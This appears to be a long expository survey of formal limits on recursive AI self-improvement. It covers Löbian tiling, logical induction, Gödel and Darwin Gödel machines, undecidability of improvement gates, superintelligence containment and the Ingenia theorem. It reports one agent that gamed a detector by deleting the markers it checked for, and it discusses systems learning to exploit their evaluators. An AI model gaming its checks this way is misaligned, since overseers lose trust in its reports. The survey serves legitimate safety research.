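The agent can still trust a system weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can build one that uses T₉₉, which can build one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations, the successor has only ordinary arithmetic.

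Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider this unsatisfactory, because the agent loses some of its reasoning power every time it builds a successor, even though nothing in the task requires the loss. However, this is a weak barrier to superintelligence. Chalmers's hundredfold gain in intelligence needed only 49 generations, and a designer can start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ to avoid running out of theories.

The successors also get weaker only in what they can prove. They may be faster than their parents, know more, and search better. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether machines could build anything more complex than themselves. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he expected a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build more complex ones. Löb's theorem limits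 what a machine can prove about the machine it builds, but not what it can build.

### Keeping the same logic

Benja Fallenstein found a method, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call parametric polymorphism, that lets the successor use exactly the same system as its parent. The system contains a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. An added axiom lets the agent trust its own proofs in a slightly weakened form: if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, then the statement holds for κ − 1.

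Suppose the agent's rule is to act only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. It can check the present step directly. Its successor will follow the same rule, so the successor will have a proof covering κ steps, and the agent can conclude that κ − 1 of them really will be safe. Adding the present step makes κ, so the agent can approve the successor. The same reasoning works in every generation, and each successor keeps all of its predecessor's axioms.

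In exchange, the agent gives up certainty about the indefinite future and knows only that things will go well for κ steps. People who trust the system can see that the argument works whatever number κ stands for, but the agent cannot conclude this itself. The method also works better for goals such as avoiding harm at every step than for goals with no deadline.

An agent that trusts its successor too much can fail at a goal that has no deadline. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some time, and it does not matter when. The agent trusts that its future self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does not press it today. It reasons the same way every day after that and never presses the button. A method that simply restored full self-trust would allow mistakes like this one.

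Payor's solution to the chocolate problem redefines a safe program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T *proves* safe in the same sense. Proving the original program safe required showing that its successors would actually be safe. Under the new definition, it is enough to show that a proof of safety will exist whenever the program accepts a successor, which is obvious because the program accepts nothing without such a proof. The new program can therefore accept its own copy, and it also accepts the original design.

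Someone outside the system still has to trust T to conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate. Payor notes that the idea is at least 13 years old and also calls the solution brittle. The program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists, because this adds one more layer of proof than the definition allows.

### Replacing proof with probability

Another approach is to give up the demand for certainty. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, 2013) considers a reasoner that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. The paper proves that some assignment P has this property for every φ and all rational numbers a and b:

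if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Such a reasoner knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. This imprecision lets it avoid the liar paradox. If a sentence amounts to "my probability is below 50%", the reasoner gives it a probability of exactly 50% and remains unsure whether the true figure is slightly lower.

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but does not provide a program to compute it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski, one of the few researchers still working on tiling, compares P with a reflective oracle, a related tool that lets a computation get the output of any computation, including its own, in advance. No real computer can do this. The oracle also makes trust too easy, because a reasoner that can foresee everything its successor will do doesn't need Vingean reflection.

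*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that a computer can run and that treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow program keeps proving theorems. The prices must prevent any trader who uses an efficient strategy and will risk only a limited amount from making unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets this condition a logical inductor.

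Many useful properties follow from this condition. If an efficient program keeps producing statements that are all true, a logical inductor learns to believe new ones long before anyone proves them. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in them at low prices and waiting for the proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, compares this with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them. If its underlying formal system is consistent, a logical inductor also learns to expect that the system will produce no contradiction within any computable length of time specified in advance. Gödel's second theorem allows this kind of confidence, even though it prevents the system from proving its own consistency.

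The corresponding form of trust in a successor would be something like this:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately

If a reasoner learns that it will later be more than 90% confident of φ, it should be about 90% confident now. Even this principle fails if the 90% cutoff is sharp. If φ is the liar sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 90%", a reasoner that learns its later probability is above 90% can see that φ is false, and should give it a probability near zero. Logical inductors avoid this problem because their self-trust condition changes gradually from "no" to "yes" over a narrow range of probabilities near 90%.

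Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it does not make decisions, and its guarantees apply in the long run, with few that cover any particular day. But it shows that a reasoner can come to trust its future beliefs without contradicting itself. A logical obstacle that applied to every reasoner capable of thinking about itself would also rule out logical inductors, which the algorithm shows are possible.

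### Recent work on tiling

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. They credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance to modify that self, it would not prefer to do so.

Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. One version chooses a single plan covering every possible situation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some plan without the modification would produce the same behaviour, and they assume that only behaviour affects the outcome. But this agent has already decided what to do in every situation, so we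 learn little from this result about trusting a successor whose actions we cannot predict.

A more realistic version of the agent chooses one action at a time, and Demski and colleagues need five assumptions to prove that it has no strict preference for modifying itself. One is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications. Another is that the agent can judge how valuable its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

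Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action might disrupt the agent's computation. In the earlier paper, only a separate class of actions could modify the agent, and those actions always worked. An unsigned article, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, addresses the assumption about future choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by up to ε, then no self-modification looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. The article also argues that for certain learning agents, the average error shrinks to zero. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the AI safety research programme MATS, Demski now models human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the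 first should trust the second.

These theorems concern stability, not improvement. They describe an agent that sees no advantage in changing how it makes decisions. A real system has limited computing power and may have good reasons to replace slow code or a poor search method. The 2025 theorem does not cover such changes.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, before the work on tiling, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. Its axioms describe its code, its hardware, the known properties of its environment, and its utility function. While one part of the program works on the current task, another searches through possible proofs. The machine makes a rewrite only when it has proved that switching now would bring higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search.

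*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes this as a "proof-carrying gate", an automatic procedure that accepts a proposed successor only if it comes with a proof. Schmidhuber also showed that the rewrites are optimal relative to the axioms and the utility function. A proof that the machine should switch now already takes later options into account, because the alternative to switching includes waiting for a better rewrite. Optimality in this sense does not imply that the machine will find a useful rewrite quickly, or at all.

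A program can have access to its own code without paradox. Zhang and colleagues use a standard result in computability theory to construct a program that simulates its own source code and can modify it, and they prove that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine under one definition of equivalence. The difficulty comes when the machine has to evaluate a successor that will also act on proofs. It might be able to show that new code does exactly what the old code does, but in half the time. But if a rewrite is valuable because of proofs that the new machine has yet to find, the old machine needs a basis for relying on those proofs, and Löb's theorem restricts what that basis can be.

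A simpler, practical problem is that nobody knows how to find the proofs a Gödel machine requires when the program is large and learns from noisy data. Developers have therefore kept the idea of a self-rewriting program but replaced the proofs with experiments.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. The system then repeats these steps:

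1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies records of its own failures, proposes a change, and edits its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The archive keeps weaker agents because they sometimes lead to better ones later. After 80 rounds, the system's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Its changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them. The underlying language model stayed the same, so all the gains came from changes to the surrounding program.

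Another system from 2025, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified by editing its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, tries to better choose which agents to build new ones from. A high-scoring agent may have descendants that perform poorly, so the system estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants is likely to perform. Its developers reported better results than earlier methods with less computing time, and said one of its agents matched the best human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), the tests evolve along with the agents, but only at set intervals, so that the agents have stable tests to improve against in between.

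An experiment can mislead in ways that a proof cannot. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine asked it to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One of the resulting agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) warns that higher benchmark scores do not by themselves show that such systems are safe or have improved at anything outside the test. Chen and colleagues rank checking methods from formal verifiers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the checks are strongest.

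Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, try to recover some of the rigour of a proof. Their system accepts a change only if the statistical evidence for it is strong enough, and it limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. A fixed standard for each test would not limit that overall risk. If every useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 99%. But if the system allows a risk of 2.5% on the first test, 1.25% on the second, and halves the allowed risk for each later test, the total never exceeds 5%. Each test therefore requires stronger evidence than the last, and the system will reject some genuine improvements. Wu and colleagues measure the trade-off between harmful changes accepted, good changes missed, and the resources used in testing.

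A reader of Payor's article suggested a similar approach for chains of successors, in which the chance of going wrong must shrink fast enough with each generation to keep the total risk small.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Some AI researchers doubt that Löb's theorem has much to do with real systems. People make reasonably good predictions about their colleagues and their own future behaviour without proving that their reasoning is reliable. As with the halting problem, a self-improving system could also keep to successors that are easy to analyse, and require each one to come with a proof of safety.

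Those who take the obstacle seriously reply that such proofs work only while the system can understand the successor's design. The first system in a long chain cannot analyse the millionth, which will use methods that nobody has invented yet. It needs a general argument that each generation will accept only safe successors, and Löb's theorem makes that kind of argument difficult. They also doubt that ordinary judgement is reliable enough for a very long series of changes. A system that makes a billion changes has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster only if the risk at each change is no more than about 1 in 100 billion.

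This is a serious argument about safety, but it does not show that self-improvement must stop. The calculation assumes that any one mistake is fatal, but developers can often detect a bad change and revert it. A system can also keep improving itself without the guarantee, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Löb's theorem therefore blocks one kind of self-improvement, in which every system must prove that its successor is safe and the successor's logic must be at least as strong as its own. Even this kind becomes possible if the system accepts a limited guarantee, such as the one parametric polymorphism provides.

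Demski has largely abandoned trying to solve the problem within logic. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, he writes that he has "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because probabilistic results look strong enough and need less suspicious solutions. He would rather prove, under reasonable assumptions, that a whole system has certain safety properties than demand a proof about every action. Payor disagrees that probabilities are needed and expects that whatever works with them can also work in logic. He also asks what reason we would have to trust a system's probabilities on questions of safety. Logical inductors offer some assurance, since badly founded beliefs can do only finite damage over infinite time. But a developer deciding whether to switch on a particular successor needs to know whether the system's probabilities are reliable at that moment.

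## Undecidability and the test for improvement

A self-improving system that does not rely on proofs has to test its successors, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with programming problems. The test is also a gate, accepting or rejecting changes based on scores instead of proofs. Ideally the gate would be sound, meaning that it accepts only improvements, and complete, meaning that it accepts every improvement. Computability theory shows that no gate can be both for every possible program.

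### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on behaviour, meaning which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting.

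To prove the theorem, suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks some property P. (If it has P, use the opposite property instead.) Let g be a program that has P. To find out whether some program T halts on an input I, we can write a new program N that runs T on I, throws away the result, and then does whatever g would do. If T halts, N behaves like g and so has P. If T runs forever, so does N, and N lacks P. A program that could always tell whether a program has P would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

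For a fixed present system, being better than that system is a semantic property of programs if "better" depends only on behaviour, and it is non-trivial if some programs are better and others are not. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a gate that is both sound and complete. Speed does not count as behaviour here, so the theorem does not directly cover a rewrite that only makes a program faster. But checking that the faster program still gives the same outputs is also undecidable.

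### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Brian Moser and colleagues made this argument concrete in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They acknowledge that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. But their proof constructs a specific program that defeats the gate, and they use the same construction to study search.

They begin with a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the old program p output 0, so that it scores 0, and let V be any gate that always halts. The new program q works like this:

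1. It runs V to find out whether V accepts q as a replacement for p.
2. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has missed an improvement, so V is not complete. Moser and colleagues see this as the formal counterpart of a familiar problem, in which a system learns to predict and exploit its evaluator.

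The argument works for almost any score, as long as the score depends on behaviour and rates one program above another. The new program, q, imitates the worse program if the gate accepts q and the better one, h, if the gate rejects it. But little is lost by rejecting q, because a rejected q behaves exactly like h, which anyone building q must already have. Nothing in the proof stops the gate from accepting h itself, so the system can still get the improvement.

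### Search, chance and secrecy

The second theorem of Moser and colleagues concerns finding one good successor, which might be easier than judging all of them. A searcher receives the code of a generator, a program that produces a list of proposals. The searcher must return an improvement if the list contains one, and must never return anything else from the list. No searcher that always halts can do this for every generator.

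To see why, suppose a generator first proposes a program q and then proposes only copies of the old program. When q runs, it computes what the searcher would choose from this list. If the searcher would choose q, then q outputs 0 and is useless. If the searcher would choose anything else, or nothing, then q outputs 1 and was the only improvement available. Rice's theorem does not cover this case, because the searcher only has to find one improvement and can read the generator's code.

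Developers usually choose their own generator and have no reason to choose the hostile one. But a capable system might learn to predict the gate's decisions from earlier ones or from a reviewer's comments. It could then come to behave like the hostile generator without anyone having designed it to.

Adding randomness to the gate does not avoid the first theorem. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and is right with probability at least 2/3 in every case. An ordinary program can run it on every possible sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability that it accepts. If the program accepts whenever that probability is at least 1/2, it is a sound and complete gate, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop a proposer from writing q, but q still exists. Giving the gate a memory does not help either, because there is a q for each state of the memory.

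Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because they do not model people as programs. This exception does not show that people can do what programs cannot. If some program could reproduce the person's judgements, the first theorem would apply to the person and the gate together. The arguments of Lucas and Penrose do not establish that no program could.

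### Limited tests and proxy drift

The obstacle disappears when the tests have a time limit. A program's bounded score is 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are also limited, a searcher can run every proposal for T steps and return the first whose bounded score beats the old program's. The searcher always halts, never returns a program whose bounded score is no better, and finds an improvement in the bounded score if the list contains one. This is the third theorem, and a proof checker has verified all three.

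The earlier trick fails because q would have to run the whole searcher inside itself. The searcher runs candidates for T steps each, so it takes more than T steps in total, and q runs out of time and scores 0. The time limit can grow from round to round, as long as the gate can calculate it in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, assuming that everything about the interaction is finite and computable. The searcher then has to consider every way the interaction could go. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ histories, so a guarantee that is possible in principle may require far too much computation in practice.

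Most real self-improvement happens in this bounded setting, since developers set time limits and try a finite number of candidates. But the guarantee covers only the bounded score, which is a proxy for what the developers want. Suppose there are six tasks. A system's true score is the number it would eventually complete, and its bounded score is the number it completes within a time limit. The first version would complete all six, but none within the limit. Each update makes the system fast at one slow task but unable to do another, so its bounded score rises while its true score falls.

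| Version | In time | Too late | Never | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate judges the bounded score correctly every time and accepts every update. The bounded score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. This happens without any program referring to itself or anyone trying to cheat.

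Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit. Once the limit is long enough, the first version scores 6 and the last scores 3, which makes the loss obvious. They leave open how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

At least one real system has detected drift by itself. Partway through the autonomous training run that Chen and colleagues describe, candidates were setting records on the system's own development score without improving on the external target. The system could detect this because it had an external signal to compare with its own score, and it began to treat the misleading score as evidence against a candidate.

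### What a cautious gate misses

A gate can easily be sound or complete if it does not have to be both, since rejecting everything makes it sound and accepting everything makes it complete. The Gödel machine's proof-carrying gate is more useful, and it is sound if its proof system proves only truths. But Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements.

A program can list every change the gate would ever accept, by going through all possible proofs in order, but no program can list every genuine improvement. Suppose one could, and consider the entries in which the new program simply outputs 1. This new program improves on exactly those old programs that never output 1 on input 0, so every such old program would eventually appear on the list. We could then find out whether any given program outputs 1 on input 0 by running it while watching the list, because one or the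 other would eventually give the answer. Rice's theorem shows that this is impossible. The gate's list must therefore leave out infinitely many improvements, because if it left out only finitely many, we could complete it by adding them by hand.

This does less harm than it may seem to. With this simple score, the gate can always prove that a successful new program outputs 1 by running it. It may be impossible to prove that the old program never will, but a developer whose present system demonstrably fails does not have this difficulty. With a more demanding score, such as one that rewards a program for halting on every input, it may be the new program's success that is impossible to prove. Even so, a gate can miss infinitely many improvements and still accept infinitely many others.

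*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares this kind of gate with a classifier, which sorts changes into safe and unsafe without proof. Suppose the risk allowed on each change falls as a power of the number of changes, fast enough to keep the total risk finite. The paper proves that no classifier can then deliver unlimited total benefit, but a gate that verifies each change can. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, a verifying gate accepted 35.2% of the good changes and, under certain conditions, no harmful ones.

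Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. The theorems guarantee that every gate fails on some possible program. A self-improving system can tolerate such failures if its gate recognises a good supply of improvements and it loses no more from bad changes than it gains from good ones. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, and they too think that sustained self-improvement may be possible.

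Undecidability therefore rules out only self-improvement that relies on an automatic test that never wrongly accepts or rejects any program. It could also slow self-improvement, since a cautious test rejects some good ideas. But the theorems don't show how many it would reject, or how long the system would take to find others.

### Certifying generality

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) considers whether a system could recognise that it, or its successor, has general intelligence. The paper defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. An agent qualifies if it meets nine conditions, including breadth, the ability to transfer skills to new tasks, and robustness to small changes in a task.

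On this definition, an agent can be general in one environment and not in another. Suppose a general agent may fail on at most 5% of the tasks it meets. If the mix of tasks changes so that one the agent cannot do comes up 6% of the time, the agent is no longer general, although it has not changed.

Since the conditions depend only on behaviour, Majumdar applies Rice's theorem and concludes that no procedure can correctly decide which agents qualify, so no agent can contain one. Recursive self-improvement would then be "ill-posed" if it depended on a system certifying its own generality or its successor's.

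This use of Rice's theorem is questionable. The theorem concerns programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents must keep within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks, and a computer can work out the score on each, an examiner with enough time could run every agent on every task. Even if the result is correct, it rules out only a procedure that is right about *all* agents. A generally intelligent agent that always answers "yes" is right about itself, although its answer is not evidence that it is generally intelligent. A superintelligence needs to outperform people, who have never certified their own generality, and it can do so without a certificate. Majumdar says that the framework is not an argument against progress in AI.

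*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that a system can sometimes certify what it has learned for infinitely many cases. In one example, a teacher has a secret rule about whole numbers. The rule uses certain of a number's last three binary digits, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of those digits are 1s. The learner knows the form of the rule but not which digits matter. It asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and gets the answers "no", "yes" and "yes". Two rules fit these answers. One uses the last two digits, and the other uses only the third from the end. They disagree about the number 1, so a learner that guessed the wrong rule would pass all three tests and still make mistakes.

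The question about 6 was useless because its answer followed from the other two answers. If the learner asks about 1 instead, only one rule is left, and the learner knows that its answers will be right for every number from then on. It can be certain because it knows what form the rule takes. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract the information needed for such certainty from arbitrary programs, but a designer who already has that information can use it.

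The same paper contains a theorem about what repeated self-revision can achieve. Even if a program rewrites its problem-solver, its tests, and the part of itself that does the rewriting, a single ordinary program can simulate the whole process from the beginning. Any problem the process solves was therefore already computable, so no amount of self-revision will solve the halting problem. Outside information changes this only if it supplies answers that no program could compute from what the system already had.

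Chen and colleagues take an earlier version of this theorem to rule out the qualitative jump in capability that accounts of self-improvement often assume. But the computable problems already include perfect play at chess and the search for a proof of any given length. With unlimited time and memory, a computer from the 1950s could solve every problem that today's fastest machines can. The machines differ in speed and storage, which Lu's theorem does not limit. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps storing answers that took it a long time to work out, so that it can answer more and more questions quickly while still solving only computable problems. Lu does not claim that practical improvement has a ceiling.

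### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that undecidability limits the people who would try to control a superintelligence. It assumes that the machine exists and that its keepers want a procedure that examines its program and the state of the world, and lets the program run if and only if it will not harm anyone. To show that no such procedure exists, the paper takes any program T and input I and constructs a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a procedure that could always detect harm would solve the halting problem.

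This theorem assumes that a superintelligence exists, so it doesn't rule one out, block any route to it or limit the pace of progress towards it. It also shows less about control than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the assumption that a superintelligence can run any program, but an ordinary laptop can do that too, apart from its limited memory. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs with practical confidence and no formal guarantee of safety, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

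Their definition of containment also requires the keepers to permit everything harmless and stop everything harmful. This is the same double demand that no gate for improvements can meet. Keepers can stay safe by never running the machine, or by running it only when they have a proof of safety, which may still give them some use of it.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the core of Alfonseca and colleagues' argument to Rice and disputes that it shows what they claim. Alfonseca and colleagues had also used Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Matthew Fox built on their work in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* and found that Rice's theorem does not in general apply to traits of machines in this way.

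Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it with the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is the machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No program can identify busy beavers of every size, and even the five-state case was open when they wrote. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is undecidable.

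Developers can also build systems that are easier to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can verify the alignment of an arbitrary model. They propose architectures that guarantee the desired properties from the start, including that the system always halts. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a guarantee covers only one fixed system. No algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

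That conclusion is too strong for some properties. Suppose a fixed outer program blocks every message to the outside world except chess moves, and the system can rewrite everything except that program. The system can keep changing how it plays indefinitely and still never send anything but chess moves. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such shields and counts them as sacrifices, because every such scheme gives up some freedom of self-modification, quick checking or an exact guarantee. But a shield restricts what a system may do with its abilities, and those abilities can still grow.

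## Computational complexity and the Ingenia theorem

No program can solve every instance of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. Many other problems are decidable, but the program that solves them would need longer than the age of the universe on inputs of a realistic size. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory that a problem requires grow with the size of the input. A superintelligence would have to run on real machines and finish in a reasonable time, so complexity looks like a more promising source of barriers than computability. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published a theorem from which they conclude that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on human behaviour.

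### P, NP and intractable problems

Let n be the size of the input, such as the number of digits in an integer or cities on a map. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. Complexity theorists call these problems tractable, and call a problem intractable if no program can solve it in polynomial time.

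NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A program can check proposed settings quickly, but finding settings that work may be much harder, because n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings. With 300 variables that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

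Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the reverse is false, meaning P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. SAT is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Researchers show that a new problem is NP-hard by finding a reduction, a quick way of using any solution to the new problem to solve one already known to be NP-hard. The 2024 theorem depends on the common assumption that programs that flip coins cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either.

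### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues presented the theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Unlike Penrose, they accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation. They therefore allow that a human-like program could exist, but argue that no one could find it in a realistic time.

The Ingenia theorem concerns an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a probability distribution D of human behaviour, and each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any method, including methods nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists.

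In the formal version, a situation is a string of n binary digits and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The problem, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour would be appropriate, so A only has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n). Ingenia only has to succeed with some probability δ(n). Both numbers can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. For example, if one of two possible behaviours is appropriate, n is 100, and the margin is 1/n², A has to be right 50.01% of the time.

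According to the Ingenia theorem, even this problem is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers, who work with messy data from the internet and have much more ambitious goals, face a problem at least as hard.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no particular connection to human thought. The solver can draw samples, each consisting of a string x of n binary digits and a single digit y. It also receives a number k and a promise that one of these statements is true:

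- Some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver has to tell perfection from chance. There are roughly 2ᵏ programs to consider, and the data may look like random noise until the solver finds the right one. A proof that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that the problem is intractable.

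Now suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. We could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and run M on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times (but only a polynomial number) and keep the program that does best.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

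If a perfect program exists, running M enough times will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program that short can beat chance, so nothing M produces will pass the test. M would therefore make an intractable problem tractable, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that no existing AI system can have solved the intractable problem, because each came from a process that finished. They call such systems "decoys" and expect them to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They also argue that engineers could not build language, reasoning and perception separately and then combine them, because a tractable way to do this would be a tractable way to build the whole. They consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind.

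If the proof worked, it would rule out one route to superintelligence, learning from examples of human behaviour, but not superintelligence itself. The theorem is about reproducing human behaviour, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform people, which does not require imitating them. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing like one. AlphaZero learned chess from the results of games against itself, without any records of human play, and the theorem does not cover that kind of learning.

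### The same proof applied to ImageNet

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Guerzhoy found a gap in the reduction. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the criticism in 2026.

The gap is that D changes meaning partway through. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction, M receives samples from whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and the only restriction is that a polynomial-time program can generate them. M is only required to learn from human behaviour. If it fails on other data, it can't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction. Similarly, a system that can learn English from English text need not be able to learn anything from text in a strong cipher.

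According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix requires M to work for every distribution. The proof is then valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. This is a worst-case result, and human behaviour may not be the worst case. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, which is NP-hard in general but easy for formulas in which every condition involves at most two variables, so anyone who claims that a particular formula is hard has to show something about that formula.

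Every step of the proof still holds if we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". The proof would therefore show that nobody can feasibly train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, which a neural network learned to do in 2012. Guerzhoy allows for the remote possibility that this task is intractable and the network succeeded anyway, and so adds a task that is certainly easy. The proof would also rule out training a program to separate images whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones.

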